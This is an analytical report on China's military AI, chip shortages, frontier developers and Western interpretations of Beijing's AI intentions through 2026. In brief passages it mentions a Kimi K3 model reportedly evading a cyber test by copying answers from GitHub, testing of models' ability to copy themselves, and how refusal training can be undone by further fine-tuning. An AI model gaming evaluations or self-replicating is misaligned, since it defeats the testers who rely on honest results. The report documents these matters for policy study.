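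Human command is also harder to defend in an army whose leaders distrust their officers. If the PLA buys decision aids because brigade commanders may judge badly, it can't rely on those same commanders to notice when the aids are wrong. The PLA could give headquarters more control and let local officers approve the system's recommendations, but those officers would then formally make each decision with little influence over it.

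### A quieter high command

Xi's purges have left few senior officers who could press any view of AI on the leadership. Li Shangfu, who ran the Central Military Commission's equipment department from 2017 to 2022, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and the Party expelled him for corruption the following year. In October 2025 it expelled nine more senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission. The defence ministry announced in January 2026 that Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, were under investigation. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the commission's head of discipline, of its seven members in late 2022.

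The official accusations were about corruption and political loyalty, not AI. The early purges did not visibly disrupt ordinary buying, since AI contract awards kept rising through 2024, after Li's removal. Large secret programmes may have suffered more, because they passed through the department he had run.

If Xi decided to accept a slowdown, few generals would now have the standing to resist him. But an officer who thought the PLA was moving too fast would have to question one of Xi's own priorities at a time when doubts about loyalty were ending careers. The lack of public dissent is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it would have been a few years earlier.

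### Limits on use

China has accepted one specific limit on military AI in direct talks with the United States. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House, they also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment was new for China, but the United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022.

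Beijing probably gave up little by making the commitment. The Party guards its control over nuclear weapons more closely than almost anything else, and it is hard to imagine Xi wanting to hand the decision to use them to a machine. The two leaders didn't define human control or provide for inspections. Their statement covers the final decision, but an AI system could still produce the warning on which a leader acts, or draft the options. Chinese writers in Bresnick's review had seen a danger in using AI for early warning and nuclear command. The two governments reached a further understanding on military AI in November 2026.

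China's position on autonomous weapons is less strict than it sounds. In April 2018 its diplomats told a UN expert group that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China's working paper defined such a weapon by five features: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention for its whole mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that may exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, and a drone that chooses its own targets but can be recalled would fall outside the definition.

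China also didn't endorse the non-binding documents on responsible military AI from international summits in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States declined to sign the A Coruña document too.

Talks at the UN have moved slowly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in 2023 governments asked the expert group to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding what legal form it would take. By September 2026 more than 70 states thought the draft was ready for negotiations. The next month Sun Xiaobo, a senior Chinese foreign ministry official, called at the UN for stronger multilateral arms control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

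Governments had a chance to act on such calls at the conference in Geneva that November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against. Its director singled out the United States, Israel and Russia as opponents, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The governments agreed to further work on rules but left open whether these would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. With those two countries resisting, Chinese diplomats had little need to block anything themselves, so the conference was a poor test of whether China would accept a binding rule.

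A treaty on autonomous weapons also wouldn't slow frontier AI, because it would restrict how armed forces use models but still let companies train better ones.

### A constituency for reliable weapons

None of these studies found a PLA officer or defence researcher arguing that Chinese laboratories should train less capable models. Many officers and researchers want weapons that work, and they ask for cleaner data, secure networks and proper tests. Meeting these requests might mean that the PLA fields some systems later. But they would have no reason to object to the laboratories' work, because a model that makes fewer mistakes and resists deception would solve part of their problem.

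The PLA's view of the competition also discourages restraint. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general who used to head the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake rivals. An officer who agrees and thinks the United States is ahead will suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American advantage. The same officer might welcome an American pause or a fixed ceiling on capability.

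It is less certain how hard the PLA would resist a slowdown. A limit on new models would soon affect cyber units, but most of the published purchases could go ahead with existing models. A general who opposed a slowdown to protect the sonar and translation projects would have a weaker case than the rhetoric about intelligentized warfare implies.

Officers who care about reliability could help in narrower negotiations. Bresnick suggests talks on testing standards and on limiting AI in nuclear command, and Probasco and colleagues want the two countries to discuss decision-support systems. These researchers doubt that such talks would soon lead to binding agreements, but the talks would at least address dangers that Chinese military writers have already described in their journals.

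## Chinese AI companies, scarce chips and the state's push for adoption, 2025 to 2026

The PLA mostly adapts models that commercial companies have trained, so the pace of Chinese AI depends on a few companies and on the chips they can get. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to the best model OpenAI sold at the time, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and was little known outside the industry.

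### What success brought

China's leaders embraced DeepSeek immediately. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out, and four weeks later he attended Xi's meeting with the heads of China's best-known private companies. Local governments, hospitals and state-owned companies began installing DeepSeek's models within weeks.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports. Nobody published such a rule, so it is unclear how many people it covers. Such travel limits would make it harder for Chinese engineers to attend the informal meetings where Chinese and American researchers discuss safety.

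In March 2025 the head of the NDRC announced a state-guided venture fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan for AI and other new industries. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. The requirement helps Huawei but gives the data centres' users slower machines, so Beijing seems willing to give up some speed for independence from American suppliers.

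### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The AI Plus programme of August 2025 names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, government and international cooperation. Its targets for uptake of AI terminals (phones, cars and other devices with AI built in), agents and similar applications are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

The programme doesn't define uptake. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, manufacturers could meet much of the target with models well behind the frontier. The programme also calls for better foundation models and more computing power, but it sets no target for how capable the best Chinese model should be.

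In October 2025 the Party issued its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It called for AI Plus across the whole economy and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial application, a narrower aim than leading in AI itself. It also called for advances in AI's basic theory, more computing power and better rules for governing AI. It used its strongest language, "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs, for a list that includes chips and basic software but not AI models. The legislature approved the plan itself in March 2026, with AI Plus still in it.

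### What the companies want and what the state pays for

Several Chinese companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost anything people can. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself.

Liang went into more detail at a private meeting with investors in May 2026, and a record of it leaked in July. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's investors confirmed the record was genuine. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The news site Huxiu, which published the full text, warns that speech-recognition software produced it, so names and figures may be wrong.

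Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI and treats its products as by-products. He described progress as a staircase on which models learned to reason in steps in 2025 and to act as agents in 2026, and must next learn continuously from experience. After that he expects a "singularity", in which a model can do nearly everything people can and develops its own successor, with robots coming last. In other remarks collected by the Chinese outlet, Liang said that the next model's main purpose is to be useful to DeepSeek's own developers, because that is the fastest way to AGI.

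There are good grounds for thinking that Liang meant what he told investors, even though a founder in that position has reason to sound ambitious. Much of what he said would not help to raise money, such as the admission that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the world's largest even if it spent 50 billion yuan. DeepSeek had also turned down easier business, including video generation, that didn't lead towards AGI. If Liang was sincere, one of China's leading developers is pursuing the self-improvement that TC260 warned about four months later in the preface to its risk framework.

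There is less evidence that the state shares this aim. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. Beijing's city government has promised to support models that evolve on their own. National policy, however, measures success by how widely AI is used. The Wire China's *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock* (2026) describes a similar change in the market, where companies no longer compete only to make the smartest model.

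The way China distributes its chips is better evidence of whether it is racing to build AGI than the slogans are. A government in such a race with too few chips would probably give most of them to one or two developers. But Liang complained that many Chinese companies train foundation models, which spreads resources thinly and wastes some. He expected the market to reduce the field to about four companies, and didn't mention any state plan to do so. A secret project could still exist, but it would have to compete for the same scarce hardware.

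Scarcity may partly explain the emphasis on adoption. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese companies' focus on efficient models and on AI for the physical world both to Beijing's priorities and to the companies' lack of computing power and capital. The two causes are hard to separate while the shortage lasts. Liang, at least, would use additional chips to train bigger models, and said DeepSeek was still far from the point where making models bigger stops helping.

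The state is mainly trying to spread useful AI and make its own chips, while allowing and partly financing companies that want to build much more capable models. A cap on the most capable models would therefore hinder the government's published programme less than it would hinder DeepSeek. If chips became plentiful, the state might begin to race as well, which AI Plus does not rule out.

### Too few chips

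The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. It also restricts the equipment Chinese factories would need to make equally good chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target of the controls is advanced AI. By its count, GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors to train, and a 2030 model might take millions.

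Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, can't fill the gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip and found that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. David Feith, in a paper on the Hudson Institute's website, cites a lower estimate, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of American production. That estimate compares Huawei with all American production, not just Nvidia's, which may explain part of the difference. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home.

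The worst bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to make much more of it by 2028, but by then the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more than the supply of memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI has also estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill the buildings, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation. Three of the four suitable buildings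 seemed to be running, with about 113,000 chips that together match about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit.

That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

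A country can have a small largest site and still have plenty of chips elsewhere. China's total isn't reassuring for its developers either. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, and each does roughly three-quarters of the work of an H100. All of them together would equal about 60 percent of Colossus 2. (This leaves out Huawei's older chips and the Nvidia chips that China has bought, rented or smuggled. In July the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using banned ones.)

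DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, according to Liang's figures in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Liang thought that training a model as big as the largest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's much faster GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek also has to serve its users, and AI Plus should bring many more. Chips used to serve them are unavailable for training, so the push for adoption may slow frontier development until Huawei can make more chips.

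The United States could relieve the shortage faster than Huawei can. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an improved H100, to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### How many months behind

The best public Chinese model was about three months behind the best American one in early December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a public American model had first reached the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier.

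Other estimates use different tests and dates. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

| Measure | Estimated lag |
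|---|---|
| Raschka's index, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka's index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| LessWrong post, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| LessWrong post, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Liang, May 2026 | 12 to 18 months |

All of these except Liang's compare open-weight models with closed ones. That is a fair proxy for comparing China with the United States as long as the best open models are Chinese, but it leaves out any closed Chinese models.

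The lag depends on which date is used. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because no better open model has come out. Customers could use K3.1 Pro online from 23 October, which would make the lag at launch only 52 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 at launch on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

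The choice of test matters even more. A developer can tune a model to do well on public questions, deliberately or not, so the gap on private benchmarks is probably closer to the difference users would notice on unfamiliar work. Liang gave his estimate in a discussion of computing power, so it may describe resources as much as models. It also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. He said DeepSeek hoped to cut the gap to six or even three months.

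All these figures measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level. The time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level is a different quantity, which can be estimated roughly from Mozilla's numbers. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, a gap of about 0.8 of a doubling. The task length closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, which gives the 4.4 months in the table. For open models it doubled every 3.9 months, and at that pace they would need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level.

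Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, whereas Liang told investors that DeepSeek would publish even its strongest. If other Chinese companies also publish their strongest models, the gap between the two countries' best models, released or not, is three months plus however long the American companies wait before release. The best current estimate of the gap between public models is three to four months.

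### What companies do about danger

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not a company, produced the most detailed Chinese framework for frontier risks. Its February 2026 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested whether models can copy themselves when resources are short and proposed ways to reduce such risks. The industry's December 2024 pledge set no capability threshold at which a company would stop.

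Companies may also test more than they publish. DeepSeek has not revealed even the scope or timing of its reported evaluation of frontier risks. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao attribute this kind of secrecy partly to the authorities' caution, which leads companies to withhold information about risks. The secrecy might not matter much to the CAC, which can ask for the results, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust a joint slowdown would learn nothing from unpublished results.

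Moonshot has been more open about hacking. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published joint findings on its earlier model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models. The British institute blamed a faulty setup for K3's evasion of its cyber test in August, according to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

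Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. In the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the earlier K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Moonshot showed real restraint by deliberately releasing a weaker model than it could have, which puts it at a disadvantage with customers who do legitimate security work. The cuts took away 9.5 points, but other improvements since K3 had added 57, so the public still got a far better hacking tool than the one it replaced. Moonshot's decision also didn't bind its competitors, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

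Removing training data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. A user can often undo refusals with a little extra training, because the model still has the knowledge. Restoring missing knowledge takes more skill and effort, because someone has to find suitable material and train the model on it. A capable team could still do that, and would have a good start with a model that solves 81 percent of the tasks.

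### Weights that nobody can recall

If Chinese and American companies agreed to stop training stronger models, K3.1 Pro would still be on computers around the world, and no government could withdraw it. A slowdown can therefore limit only later models, and each open release before a slowdown begins raises the level of AI that stays available to everyone.

People would also keep improving the published models. They can train them further on specialised data, connect them to better tools and run many copies together, with far less computing power than building a new frontier model takes. This work would include useful medicine and engineering as well as hacking. A limit on large training runs would not restrict it, and extending the limit to cover it would require monitoring thousands of organisations instead of a few companies.

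The timing of an agreement matters because a developer that expected a ban on new releases might hurry to publish its best model first. Negotiators could reduce that risk by restricting publication before training. But this would mostly affect Chinese companies, since leading American ones already keep their best weights private. It would also go against AI Plus, which promotes open-source AI.

Chinese AI companies might lose less by ending the publication of model weights than they would claim. Liang says openness has no effect on DeepSeek's revenue, because the company sets prices that recover the cost of its hardware in ten months and outside firms running the same model can't match those prices. If that is right, DeepSeek could stop publishing weights and keep its customers. It would lose some goodwill among researchers, and perhaps some staff who work there partly because it publishes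 openly.

Open weights make it easier for foreign governments to check on China. British and American testers can obtain and examine the weights of a model like K3.1 Pro without asking Beijing's permission, whereas outsiders need the company's help to examine the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, perhaps because an agreement required it, outsiders would lose their best way of measuring how far behind those companies are.

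## How Western officials and analysts have read Chinese intent, 2023 to 2026

Western analysts who read largely the same Chinese documents hold four different views of what Beijing wants from AI. Each view implies a different response from Beijing to a US offer of a coordinated slowdown. Few of these analysts discuss such an offer directly, so the predictions below are partly inference.

| View of China | Likely response to an offered slowdown | What would count against the view |
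|---|---|---|
| It will race whatever others do | Refuse, or sign and cheat, unless it has clearly lost | Years without a national AGI effort; a costly limit that Beijing accepts and keeps |
| It is a fast follower that mainly wants adoption | Accept a cap on the best models if adoption can continue, but prefer that America pause alone | The state gathers chips and money behind one or two developers |
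| The race is largely a Western story | Respond to American behaviour, so an offer has a fair chance if hostile measures stop | A Chinese AGI programme that began before American pressure, or that speeds up as pressure eases |
| Its elites increasingly fear losing control of AI | Negotiate seriously about shared limits and ways to check them | Officials reject limits even on terms that don't favour America |

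The views can overlap. A government could care mostly about adoption, worry about losing control and still start to race if it felt threatened.

### A rival that will race regardless

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the race view in June 2024, in an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. He argued in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years, so that a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in 1991.

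Aschenbrenner's chapter is about what would follow "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and he did not claim that China was already racing. Aschenbrenner argued that China could then build power stations and data centres faster than America, and steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He admitted that he did not know the Party's intentions, and allowed that it might stifle AI with regulation if it felt threatened, but he wanted America to plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

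Aschenbrenner called hopes for an AI treaty "fanciful" because a country could gain so much by cheating. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have changed little. A government that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months, and each side would fear that the other was about to try. He wanted America to build a lead of perhaps two years, use part of it for safety if necessary, and offer China a deal only once China clearly could not win. The deal would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

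In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this plan assumes China would not attack before America reached superintelligence. Aschenbrenner had seen that danger, and meant the deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the plan assumes Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

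On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority when goods are scarce.

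The Commission's report provides little evidence that China had such a programme. Its introduction mentions AI only in a list of industries Beijing wants to dominate, alongside batteries and aviation. Commissioner Jacob Helberg nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, said in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he had told the other commissioners to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. This is an argument for the programme as insurance. It would apply whether or not China was racing, so a lack of evidence could never count against the programme. When Axios raised the risk of losing control, Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government,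 which doesn't address the possibility that neither government could control it.

Specialists in Chinese research provided better evidence. Hannas, Chang and Chou found in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring approaches to AGI other than large language models. An analyst who only counted chips could miss progress on these approaches. But large countries normally fund several lines of research, and doing so falls well short of a crash programme.

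By mid-2026 the race view had a mixed record. Chinese developers were only months behind American ones, so Aschenbrenner was right that China could compete. He had expected electricity to limit the largest training runs more than chips would, but China had plenty of power and too few chips. The national AGI effort had not appeared either, although China's leaders had paid close attention to AI since 2017.

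In a second version of the race view, China would sign an agreement and then evade it. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to stop other countries from enforcing the other terms. This warning is more useful to negotiators than a prediction that China will refuse to sign, because it gives them a reason to insist on inspection. It is weaker as a forecast, since a country that cheats on market access may behave differently in an AI agreement when it also fears the technology.

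### A fast follower that wants adoption

In April 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tested the race view by staging a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" in *An anon asks the question*. The Believer points to Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI. That February, Gao had written in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* that the world was moving from "weak" to "strong" AI, and called AI a commanding height in great-power competition. The Bank of China had also just promised a trillion yuan over five years for the AI industry.

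The Skeptic looks at what officials did after they started using the Chinese term for AGI. When MIIT included the term in a funding round, the planned data centres had just 1,024 graphics processors, and the same round covered the metaverse. The Bank of China's funding also covered robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered across smaller sites and many were idle.

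The Skeptic's best point is that the chips are scattered, which a shortage alone doesn't explain. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It would reconsider if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources and changed their public tone.

Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies were running "several different AI races", and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026) finds that the idea of a single race oversimplifies both countries' goals. Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argues that for most sectors the ability to use AI widely matters far more than having the largest model. If so, China could gain a good deal from AI without ever leading at the frontier.

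China's own plans mostly fit this view. The NDRC has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies over decades. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it.

None of this settles how Beijing would respond to a slowdown. A government that mainly wants adoption could accept a cap on the most capable models, but would benefit more if the United States paused alone. It might therefore praise a slowdown in principle without rushing to sign an agreement.

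By mid-2026 the evidence on state spending best supported the adoption view, but that view was less reassuring about safety than it had been, because a company a few months behind the leaders can build a dangerous model even if the state isn't racing. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed whether Beijing could catch such a model before its developer published the weights. Its scenarios for Chinese AI governance ranged from letting developers carry on to full nationalisation.

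### A race mostly told in the West

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the story of a US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument at length. He reasoned that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. In his view, many of the people who tell it gain investment or lighter regulation from it. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

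The journalist Yi-Ling Liu, who co-wrote a later paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives examples of American firms citing China in policy debates in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026). In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI plan mention China more than 30 times. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that OpenAI has also used the race to argue against rules on copyrighted training material.

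These examples show that the story is useful to the companies, but a warning can be true even if someone profits from it. Aschenbrenner, for example, started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, but this has no bearing on how many chips Huawei can make. To show that the story is false, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Liu need evidence from China, and for that they rely largely on the same facts as the adoption view.

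Their claim about who tells the story is also too broad. Gao's article in the Party's newspaper used the language of great-power competition, and several Chinese founders say openly that they want AGI. The absence of a superintelligence race from official Chinese texts is weak evidence, since officials removed "military-civil fusion" from public plans while the policy continued. Rendall and colleagues are more careful, writing that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it is racing, "at any rate in public".

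Ó hÉigeartaigh's more important claim is that the story could come true, because Chinese leaders who conclude that America wants permanent dominance would have a reason to start a race they had not been running. Some evidence suggests this has begun. The American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Liu, a Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes a plausible way for American words to weaken the people in China who favour restraint.

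Other critics accept that the two countries compete but question whether either could win. Lawfare published an argument that AI has no finish line and that knowledge about it leaks quickly to rivals. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* denies that either country can achieve true dominance, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the idea of a decisive advantage. If these critics are right, Beijing would lose less by coming second, and so would have less to fear from a slowdown. But leaders could still race if they mistakenly believed a decisive advantage was possible.

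By mid-2026 some researchers shared Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, but it had little influence on the Trump administration. Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) opened its June episode on AI with clips of two cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep America's lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) treated the race between the superpowers as a fact and described it as barely controlled.

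### A shared fear of losing control

The argument over whether anyone in China shared Western fears of losing control of AI began in earnest in spring 2023. The CAC had just published strict draft rules on generative AI, and some Western safety advocates hoped that Beijing might join a treaty to halt large training runs. A Chinese contributor to an online forum replied that they had mistaken a domestic regulation for a diplomatic signal. According to this contributor, only one group in China did technical work on alignment, and its founder funded it himself. The only other significant safety organisation, Concordia AI, was still trying to recruit. The contributor saw no Chinese AI safety field after more than five years of such efforts, and expected none in another five. The contributor also said that China wanted to win and would therefore count stopping while level as losing.

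One reply came from a Chinese reader living abroad, who had given a Chinese magazine an interview on AI safety. The interview drew more than 100,000 views and, the reader said, only positive comments. Another participant accepted that few Chinese officials worried about extinction but argued that a treaty was still possible. If the Party saw language models as a threat to stability, it might gladly restrict its own in return for American restrictions. This argument is useful because the two governments wouldn't need to share a motive. But the Party already keeps American chatbots off the Chinese market, so it would gain less from such a bargain than the participant suggested.

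Later evidence went against the claim that China had no safety field. In May 2024 Concordia AI counted almost 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and identified 11 key research groups. Concordia AI has an interest in showing that the field exists, but published papers are easy to check. The company pledges and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework followed. The evidence was more consistent with the contributor's doubts about political influence, since Concordia AI also found that industry associations were mainly concerned with content and data security.

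By then the debate had moved from scientists to officials. Sheehan took the Third Plenum's sentence on AI oversight as a sign that concern had reached the top of the Party. Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, read the December 2024 pledge as showing a "surprising consensus" on safeguards between Chinese and Western developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

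Colville of the China Media Project, who interprets the pledge in light of the CAC's standards on political content, answered all three in July 2025. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had also contributed to those standards. Colville then asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and praised the government's work, while the third listed some but promoted government-sponsored ones.

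The chatbot test is good evidence of censorship but weak evidence about the pledge. A company can censor its chatbot because the law requires it and still worry that a future model will escape control. The same engineers may well work on both problems. Colville more convincingly warns that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do about such worries.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the balance between control and growth shifts with how China's leaders see their country's position. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan, because a large American lead might persuade Beijing that slowing down is too risky.

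The view that Chinese elites share the fear of losing control of AI had gained support by mid-2026, as TC260's guidance became more specific about that risk. But it explained what experts and officials wrote better than what the state did. Beijing had not offered to limit frontier model development, so the shared fear was of limited use to negotiators.

### How the readings go wrong

Optimists and hawks make several of the same mistakes, including treating a single person or publication as the Chinese state. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation. Conservative critics described the scientists as officials, accusing Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Optimists make the same mistake when they take one professor's worry as evidence that Beijing is worried.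 Gao's article is a borderline case. Gao had briefed Xi and wrote in the Party's newspaper, but ChinaTalk could point to a contrasting statement by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who outranks him, that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

Translation is another source of error, because readers can pick the meaning of *anquan* that suits their argument. The companies' pledge uses the one word throughout, and its official English version translates it as "safety and security". Readers who hope for cooperation can focus on "safety", while sceptics can read the whole pledge as a promise to censor. The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous. After the Politburo used it in April 2023, an article in *People's Daily* explained it as the opposite of specialised AI, meaning a system that can do many tasks. Foreign readers who read only the Politburo's sentence could easily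 have mistaken it for the start of a race to superintelligence.

Analysts also infer what China wants from what it can do. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's R1 proved the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build an excellent model, but it wasn't evidence of the Party's intentions, because DeepSeek's parent hedge fund had paid for the work. Sceptics make the same mistake when they treat small Chinese budgets and clusters as evidence of modest aims, since these may only reflect a shortage of chips and capital.

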